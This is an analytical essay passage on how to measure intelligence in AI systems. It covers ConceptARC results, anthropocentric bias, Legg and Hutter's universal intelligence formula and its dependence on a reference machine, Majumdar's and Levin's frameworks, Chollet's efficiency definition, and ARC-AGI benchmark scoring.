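1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits. A monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the behaviour.
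3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about how the system arrives at its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth, but they may know it is there and be unable to plan the search.
6. Analyse failures, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it. They tend to report a model's accuracy on a benchmark without checking for memorised answers or for shortcuts that the designers didn't intend. She would rather have more rigorous tests than harder ones. In August 2026, on the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she still argued that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

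Her group put the fourth principle into practice with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles simpler than those in the original ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is about a basic concept, such as inside and outside. The group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models, and asked both people and models to state the rule as well as produce the resulting grid.

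When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that either didn't fit the examples or fitted them but missed the intended concept. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 gave an incorrect rule that ignored orientation but happened to produce the correct grid, so a grader who looked only at accuracy would have marked it correct.

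The comparison with people is weakened by a difference in what each was shown. The models received each grid as an array of numbers that stood for colours, while people saw the colours. For the same puzzle, Google's Gemini gave a rule based on the numerical values of the codes, which no person looking at coloured squares could have done. Mitchell argues that the stated rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles, because the rules nearly always described the grids the models produced. That is some evidence, but a rule made up afterwards to fit the grid would describe it just as well. She treats the stated rules as only a first approximation to an explanation.

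When the group gave the models the puzzles as pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. The models did badly, but sometimes they stated the rule correctly and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged something like the size of the grid. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones get far more ARC puzzles right, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they do so for the intended reasons.

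### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Researchers who study people use the distinction between performance and competence to discount both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, say that with language models, researchers nearly always use it to discount successes. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid anthropomorphism, but they don't think one bias can correct another, and they quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

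The first bias they describe is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor.

The most familiar reason a test misses an ability is that the task makes an extra demand. Hu and Frank tested whether language models can distinguish good English, such as "every child has studied", from bad English, such as "every child have studied". They asked models which sentence was better, and they also checked which one the models assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results. A model that can't answer a question about grammar may still follow its rules, just as many people use the subjunctive correctly without being able to say what it is.

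Extra demands are especially misleading when they differ between people and models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The dogs that the man by the gate feeds are hungry". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nested clauses than people had been tested on.

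A second kind of factor is a limit on computation. A student who can't do a long multiplication in their head may do it easily on paper, and many models do much better if they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from an experimental model that refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. Anyone who tested it with only a few rounds would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

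The third kind is interference inside the model. Researchers found a small network that had already learned a general method for a type of arithmetic but kept making mistakes because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method. Further training removed the memorised answers, and the network's scores rose.

If used carelessly, these ideas raise the same problem as Macphail's null hypothesis, since somebody can always blame a failure on an auxiliary factor that nobody has found. Millière and Rathkopf partly solve this by counting a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. They think the most direct way to check is to look inside the model to see whether the failure comes from parts that play no role when it succeeds. This standard is sensible, but much harder to meet for a large commercial model than for a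 small research network.

The second bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, leads people to discount a model's success by assuming that its solution can't be general if it works differently from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf would say that a model can add if it has learned a method that works for any two numbers, even if no person adds that way. They would not say so of a model that looks up memorised sums, because it would fail on new ones. Their view helps with the question of which mechanisms to exclude, which Block's lookup table left open. They think a mechanism should count if it is general and flexible, whether or not it resembles ours.

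A model that gets the right ConceptARC grid by luck, from a rule that contradicts the examples, hasn't solved the puzzle. But a rule that fits all the examples is a legitimate solution even if the designer had a different one in mind, and marking it down for being unlike a human's would be mechanistic chauvinism. Mitchell still has good reason to care about the difference, because she wants to predict how models will behave in a world that people have organised around human concepts, where a rule about the numerical codes for colours will be no use.

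One objection is that we have to judge models by human abilities, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept that we presumably have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. In their view, a model shouldn't have to match every feature of the human version. In particular, the definition of an ability shouldn't include facts about brains, because computers would then lack the ability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. They expect researchers to revise their categories as they learn more about how models work, and perhaps to end up with categories that don't apply to people at all.

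Starting from a list of human abilities seems right, but researchers who do so will find variations on those abilities first, and may take a long time to notice an ability that has no human counterpart.

### The letter-string dispute

Both kinds of error came up in a debate about analogies. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 beat people on all but one of a set of analogy tests and came close on that one. Some of the puzzles used strings of letters. For instance, if *abc* changes to *abd*, the natural answer for *pqrs* is *pqrt*.

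Lewis and Mitchell tested whether GPT-3 could solve letter-string analogies only with the ordinary alphabet, which it had seen many times. They made up new alphabets by moving letters around or replacing them with symbols. As an invented example, suppose *b* and *u* swap places, so that the alphabet starts *a, u, c, d* and later runs *s, t, b, v*. If *auc* changes to *aud*, then *stb* should change to *stv*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake will say *stc*. People did about as well on the new puzzles as on the old ones, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

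Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the new puzzles also required counting. If *abc* changes to *abe*, the last letter has moved two places. In an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver has to find a letter's position and count on from there. The models couldn't count reliably unless they had a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet in front of them. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the gap.

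The drop in scores fits both explanations. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the 2023 results didn't carry over to unfamiliar alphabets, but not that the models had failed at analogy. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking a model to count positions in the new alphabet with no analogy involved. If it failed, and a counting tool then fixed both its counting and its analogies, that would support Webb's explanation. If it counted well but still got the analogies wrong, Lewis and Mitchell would be right.

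Even that experiment might not satisfy everyone. Someone could reasonably say that adapting to a new ordering is part of being good at analogies, in which case counting isn't auxiliary. The disagreement would then be about what "analogical reasoning" means.

These results are too old to be evidence about AI today. Current models can reason at length before they answer and can often run code, so counting a few letters should no longer be an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 in the better of its two harnesses, so it could probably solve problems with a shuffled alphabet, though that wouldn't show who was right about GPT-3.

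### One ability at a time

This way of working can be very slow. In 2007 researchers showed babies a puppet show in which a circle tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. Five years later, as Mitchell recounts, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies chose the two shapes equally often. Hamlin, one of the original researchers, replied in 2015 that the new version may have made it harder for babies to see what the circle was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

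It took 17 years to get a fairly clear answer about one ability, while OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in little more than six. Testing a model is quicker than testing a baby, since a researcher can run thousands of variations in a day and the model doesn't get tired or grow up. But somebody still has to notice flaws in the experiment, such as the bounce.

There is also no agreed way to combine the answers into an overall measure of intelligence. In 1973 a researcher named Parker gave five kinds of primate a metal bar and a knotted rope. Gibbons handled the bar most often, but macaques and lemurs handled the rope more often than gibbons did. Even a ranking of how much the animals explored objects depended on which object they were given.

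## Definitions that make no reference to humans

Parker's ranking depended on the test materials. A drastic way to avoid this would be to test every candidate on every possible task and add up the results, so that nobody could favour one kind of mind by choosing the tasks. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined such a test mathematically.

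In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Most described an individual who has goals, interacts with an environment and copes with situations that nobody could have fully foreseen. Legg and Hutter condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then defined each part of the phrase exactly.

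### From a phrase to a formula

An agent, in this sense, is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. If it guesses correctly, it keeps the coins, a reward of $1. Otherwise it gets nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

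Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that the agent understands language, so they used rewards instead of instructions, as animal trainers do. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. However, the measure can't distinguish an agent that is bad at getting rewards from one that doesn't care about them. For example, Berkson's gibbons would have seemed more intelligent when the reward was raisins than when it was celery. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

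Which agent scores higher can also depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second has overtaken it. To avoid having to choose a cutoff, Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so an agent's result in each environment is a single number between 0 and 1.

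Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. On an IQ test, 58 would be a wrong answer because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. Because simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average.

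Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results would reproduce them. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition also needs a reference machine, an idealised computer on which all the programs run.

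The complete formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m)

- **π** is the agent.
- **m** is one environment.
- **V(π, m)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over everything that chance might bring.
- **K(m)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits.
- **2^(−K(m))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. It is 1/4 for a complexity of 2 and 1/32 for a complexity of 5.
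- **Σ** means that we add up the results for all the environments.
- **Υ**, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

This formula makes no reference to people. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can only play chess. A program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward would score higher, since it could learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, weights each one by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest that the human brain may be so specialised for human senses that people would not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

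### How the ranking can reverse

The formula's scores depend on the choice of reference machine. In an invented example with only two environments, a coin game and a maze, agent A earns 0.8 in the coin game and 0.1 in the maze, while agent B earns 0.6 and 0.9. On one reference machine the coin game has a complexity of 2 and the maze a complexity of 5, so A scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.203, and B scores about 0.178. On another machine the two complexities might be swapped, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. A would then score 0.05 and B about 0.244.

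| Complexity of coin game | Complexity of maze | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.203 | 0.178 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.244 |

Neither agent has changed, but B is now the more intelligent of the two.

The choice of machine can change the weights by a large factor, although Legg and Hutter thought it would make little difference. Any such machine can imitate any other given a suitable translation program, so switching machines changes a complexity by at most the length of that program. This hardly matters for a very long string. But the weights are powers of two, and in the example a difference of three bits multiplied the maze's weight by eight. A translation program of 100 bits would be extremely short, yet it could change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

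Hutter later helped to show how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take AIXI's first action and imagine an environment in which it leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Under a set of weights, or prior, that gives this environment 99% of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99, however foolish it is afterwards. They also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the top score under some prior. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

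Another of their proofs shows that a program can get as close as you like to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do in enough of the opening turns, because later rewards count for very little. Such a program resembles Block's lookup table, which he considered no more intelligent than a toaster, but it would score very highly because the formula ignores how an agent works.

Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines in their proofs are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller compared how easily machines can imitate one another and looked for a stable average, but found that none exists. Another approach is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but that standard would still have to be chosen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes up a suggestion from Legg and Hutter to use the machine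 with the fewest internal states. That rule would stop people from picking a machine that favours a particular system, but it doesn't explain why a machine with few states should measure intelligence fairly.

The choice of reference machine matters less for prediction than for action. If an ideal predictor has to guess a computable sequence one symbol at a time, changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. An agent that acts doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it may never correct a bad initial assumption. Chen proposes to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This definition has the same problem as other definitions based on action, because an agent has to act on its predictions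 to benefit from them.

Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because K is not computable. Someone who finds a 500-bit program that describes an environment knows that the environment's complexity is at most 500 bits. To show that it is exactly 500, they would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

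Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although in practice they can check only for particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good answer to the complaint about K, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reference machine. Under the standard definition, whether an infinite sequence is random doesn't depend on the machine, so better checks all come closer to the same definition, whereas better tests of universal intelligence would come closer to a different measure for each machine.

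### The anytime test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and offers a version that can be used for this. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) had already gone further by changing the measure itself. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for any person, animal or machine, at any speed and any level of ability. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

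Drawing environments at random with Legg and Hutter's weights would not give a useful test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 very simple environments would have around 95% of the weight. Many of these, such as one that always gives the same reward, would be useless for telling agents apart. A highly intelligent agent that was careless in very simple environments would score badly.

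Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore sample a limited number of environments, using a computable measure of complexity that accounts for running time. They also require that the agent never reach a point where nothing it does can affect its rewards. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and random behaviour must average zero reward, because otherwise a high score might only mean that high rewards were easy to get. An ape could take the same test for fruit, receiving no pieces for a low reward, one for a medium reward and two for a high one. The test adapts the complexity of the environments to the examinee's level and allows more time for the complex ones.

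Legg and Hutter's definition ignored speed, so an agent that needed a thousand years for each move could count as highly intelligent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that this would make blindly searching through every possibility an acceptable way to build an intelligent system. But if a test added up the rewards earned in ten minutes, a fast agent that was slightly better than random could beat a slow and thoughtful one. If it averaged the reward per action, an agent could act at random until it happened to be ahead and then stop.

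Their solution is to count fewer of an agent's actions the longer it has been idle. An agent that makes ten moves in ten seconds and then does nothing until the 100-second mark gets credit for only the first move. If it waits any longer, its score is zero. This closes the loophole, but the designer still has to decide how much speed should count. Definitions based on learning efficiency, such as Chollet's, depend more on how much experience a system needs than on how quickly it responds.

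Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of the test that had a fixed length and ignored speed. They gave it to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. Each of the seven environments had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating pattern and left positive or negative rewards. The examinee had to work out which character was which and how they moved. The researchers showed people neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them an unfair hint.

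Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both tended to score lower on more complex patterns, so the scores weren't just noise.

The comparison favoured the algorithm, Q-learning, in some ways. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind, and it started each exercise afresh, whereas people could be misled by what they remembered from the previous one. The sample of twenty people was also small. Still, the researchers thought the main problem was that the test was not general enough. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the scores did not reflect the real difference between it and people. In his master's thesis on the same project, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), Insa Cabrera makes this an explicit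 check on the method, saying that the test should reproduce the difference in intelligence that we expect.

This is awkward for a test meant to avoid human standards, since the main evidence against it was that people didn't win. The check is reasonable, since we would also throw away a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water. But it means researchers calibrate the test on cases where they already feel sure of the answer, and they have no such cases for a very unfamiliar kind of mind.

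Alternatively, the scores may have been accurate for what the test measured. People are good at applying what they already know to new problems, and the designers had deliberately removed almost everything that would let them do so. The remaining task was to find a repeating pattern in a few dozen moves, and a simple algorithm may do this as well as a lecturer. Hernández-Orallo has since helped to develop scales for people, animals and machines that are based on what each task demands.

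### Is generality always relative?

All these proposals depend on how much weight each environment gets. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable. On Majumdar's definition, a system can be an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a scoring method, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Relative to these, it must meet nine conditions, including succeeding at most of the tasks, improving with experience and accurately judging its own chances of success. Majumdar then makes several formal claims of varying strength.

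The central result is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof picks one task the system does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight on one or the other. A single-task distribution is a strange basis for a claim about generality, but less extreme distributions can have the same effect, as in the coin game and the maze.

The theorem doesn't establish Majumdar's further claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system lose its status. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail 5% of its tasks. The proof adds more and more of a task that the system can't do, which guarantees failure only once the added share exceeds 5%. A system that currently fails 1% would still qualify after any shift of less than four percentage points. A tiny change could disqualify only a system that was already at the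 limit, as with any pass mark. The proof of a related theorem, on the impossibility of universal robustness, works only if the definition allows no failures.

A third claim, that there are limits to how far learning can transfer to new tasks, does not follow from the theorem behind it. The theorem limits the expected gap between a system's average score on the tasks it learned from and its average score on new tasks from the same distribution. The gap shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and is smaller if the system has absorbed less information about the particular tasks it saw. Testers can use this to judge how misleading their results could be.

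Majumdar's most dramatic claim is that no computer program, including the AI system itself, can reliably certify AGI. The claim rests on Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no program can take the code of any other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar infers that plans for AI systems to improve themselves are ill-posed if they rely on the system checking its own generality. But Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run for ever, while Majumdar's definition gives every system a limited budget. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them. Even without those limits, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible system, whereas an examiner normally has one system to assess.

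The remaining claim, about relativity, is correct but much less damaging than it sounds. A car's fuel consumption depends on the mix of town and motorway driving, so regulators publish a standard mix, and nobody concludes that fuel consumption is meaningless. Majumdar says that claims of AGI are undefined rather than false if they don't specify the tasks. That is a fair criticism of Huang's announcement in September and of predictions that AGI will arrive in a certain year, but it doesn't apply to a proposal that states its tasks and how much each one counts.

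If agent B had earned 0.85 in the coin game instead of 0.6, it would have done better than A in both environments, and no change in the weights could have reversed the ranking. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do better than another in every computable environment, so we can't avoid the choice of weights this way. If two agents ever behave differently, they must at some point do different things in the same situation, and there is an environment that rewards one choice for ever and never rewards the other.

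Nobody can rank agents without deciding that some environments matter less than others. That decision doesn't have to refer to humans, since a tester could choose the tasks that a bat faces at night, but someone still has to make it. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the decision is implicit in the choice of reference machine. Majumdar's definition at least requires people to state it.

### Levin's alternative

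In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposes placing systems along an "axis of persuadability" according to which tools work best for predicting and influencing them. To change what a mechanical clock does, you have to alter its parts. With a thermostat, you can change the target temperature and ignore the wiring. You can train a dog with rewards without knowing anything about its neurons, and sometimes a good argument is enough to change what a person does. The further along the axis a system is, the less detail you have to manage to change its behaviour, because the system handles more of it itself.

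This resembles Dennett's three ways of predicting behaviour, but Levin emphasises control more. In his view, someone who says a system has goals should be able to use that claim to get the system to do something new.

Levin also compares systems by how far their goals extend in space and time, a range he calls the cognitive light cone. A bacterium seeks sugar that is very close by and that it can reach very soon. A dog's goals extend further, perhaps to the edge of its territory and the next few hours. A person may work for something on another continent that will happen only after their death. The comparison doesn't require a system to have language or a brain, so Levin can apply it to cells, tissues, robots and swarms.

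One of his main examples is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a small piece. Researchers in his laboratory cut pieces out of worms and used a drug to briefly disrupt the electrical communication between the cells. Some of the pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut up the two-headed worms in water without the drug, the new pieces often grew two heads as well, although the worms' genes had not changed.

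Levin's explanation is that the tissue stores a target body shape, partly in its electrical state, and builds until it reaches that shape. The researchers changed the target and left the construction to the cells, much as someone turns up a thermostat without touching the boiler. On his scale, a piece of worm with no brain therefore belongs at least as high as the thermostat. Its goal, the layout of an entire body, is also much larger than that of any one cell.

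Critics object that almost anything will now count as a mind. A ball rolling into a valley could be said to "want" to reach the bottom. Levin answers that experiments have to settle how much of a mind something has, and of what kind. A description in terms of goals is justified only if it gives better prediction and control than a simpler one. We can predict the ball's path from the slope and gravity alone, and nobody can train the ball to prefer a different valley. For the worm, the idea of a stored target led researchers to an intervention they would not have thought of from a list of its genes. Levin accepts that very simple things end up near the bottom of the scale, but he thinks it is also a mistake to assume without testing that a system has no goals.

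If this reply is right, the framework applies the word "mind" broadly but still makes distinctions, and it supplies the condition that Dennett's thermostat lacked. A sceptic could respond that the worm just has two stable states, like a light switch, and that talk of goals adds little. Levin would have to answer with further predictions that do not follow from the switch description.

A more serious limitation is that a system's place depends on which tools we have discovered. A biologist would have put planarian tissue closer to the clock before anyone tried altering its electrical signals. A low position may therefore reflect our ignorance, just as a low test score may reflect poor elicitation. The scale of a goal is also a poor guide to skill. A crude thermostat that controlled a whole planet's temperature for a century would have an enormous goal but be no cleverer than a household thermostat.

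Language models can score very differently on Levin's two measures, persuadability and the reach of a system's goals. People influence them by giving reasons in ordinary language, which suggests that they belong near the human end of the persuadability axis, yet a model answering a single question may pursue no goal that outlasts the conversation. An AI agent that spends a day on a software project pursues a goal for longer. The high persuadability score also needs checking, because irrelevant wording can change a model's answer too. A tester would have to find out whether good arguments change the model's answers more than bad ones that sound equally confident.

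## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter's formula measures the reward a system collects, but not how the system became able to collect it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thinks this leaves out the most important part, because he sees intelligence as the process of acquiring skills and a skill as only the product. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have learned it using abilities that also work on other things. We can't infer this about Deep Blue, because its programmers did most of the thinking and wrote the result into the machine.

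Developers can make a system more skilled at a task without making it better at generalising. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or give the system enormous amounts of practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good move for every situation it has met in a video game. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored situation and copies its move. With unlimited practice, it could master any video game while barely generalising.

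### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In simplified form:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- **Value** is how much the tester cares about the task.
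- **Skill** is the level the system reaches.
- **Generalisation difficulty**, from 0 to 1, is how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples and the system's built-in knowledge already supply.
- **Priors**, also from 0 to 1, are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns.

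In an invented example, systems A and B both reach a skill of 0.8 at a card game after 0.3 units of experience. A starts with a tenth of the solution and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so (leaving out value) it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0. B's developers built in half the solution, which cut the difficulty to 0.2, so B scores only 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.2, even though it plays as well as A. If they had built in the whole solution, B would have scored zero.

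The formula counts only relevant knowledge as priors. A language model trained on the entire internet is hardly penalised for the parts that don't help with the card game, so the formula only partly supports Joscha Bach's complaint about how much these models consume.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about Occam's razor. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both examples is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 then turns out to be true as well, that rule fails, while a longer program that stores both examples and gives a new number the label of the nearest one gets it right. The shortest program that fits the training examples may discard information needed for later cases. Chollet therefore measures generalisation difficulty by how much must be added to that program for it to handle the test.

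These quantities all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and their values depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and says it isn't the one true definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that our broad everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That view seems about right. Chollet recommends comparing systems only at a level of skill that all of them can reach, so a slow learner that eventually far surpassed the others would get no credit for its extra skill.

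### From puzzles to games

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the definition. Mitchell's group later used the same format for its ConceptARC grids. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each starting grid contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the finished grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle, then bounces off. The solver's grid counts only if every cell is correct.

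The design is meant to hold constant the two quantities the formula divides by, experience and priors. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, which limits experience. To equalise priors, the puzzles use only concepts that people supposedly have from infancy. Chollet wrote most of the puzzles by hand and kept 200 of the 1,000 secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. But the score is just the share of puzzles solved. It doesn't measure priors or the difficulty of generalising, and Chollet listed the failure to measure difficulty of generalising as a weakness. He also warned that someone might find an unintelligent shortcut.

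| Version | Released | Format | Typical time for a person | What let AI systems catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | 30 seconds | Further training on each puzzle's examples during the test, then models that reason before answering |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Grid puzzles with more steps and interacting rules | 5 minutes | Better reasoning and probably a great deal of practice on similar puzzles |
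| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | 8 minutes for a completed game | Reasoning models that keep track of what they have learned |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and an annual competition. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they grew far larger. The best competition entry reached about 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024, and the breakthrough then came with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was much faster. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, less than the $5 that human participants received. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December 2026 four competition teams had passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had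 scored 91.25%.

ARC Prize believes that some of this skill came from training on ARC-like data, whether or not developers intended it. A model can invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until few puzzles are really new to it. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids as plain numbers and described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, which weren't in the prompt. The model had clearly been trained on ARC material, but we can't tell from this how much of its score depended on that.

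### Scoring the games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

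ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco, 458 of them according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* and 486 according to the technical report. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game met this threshold. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize's figures add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of fourteen finished another.

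The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

Level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%. No game can score more than 100%, and the final result is the average over all the games. The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap on level scores before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the report's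 text agrees with the documentation, and so does the official scorer's formula as *VISTA* (2026) reproduces it.

The human baseline has changed once. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. On 14 April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level and raised the cap from 1.00 to 1.15. It also republished fifteen of the games that day, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable, as *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out. The median covers only people who completed the level, so when just two people finished a game, the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two.

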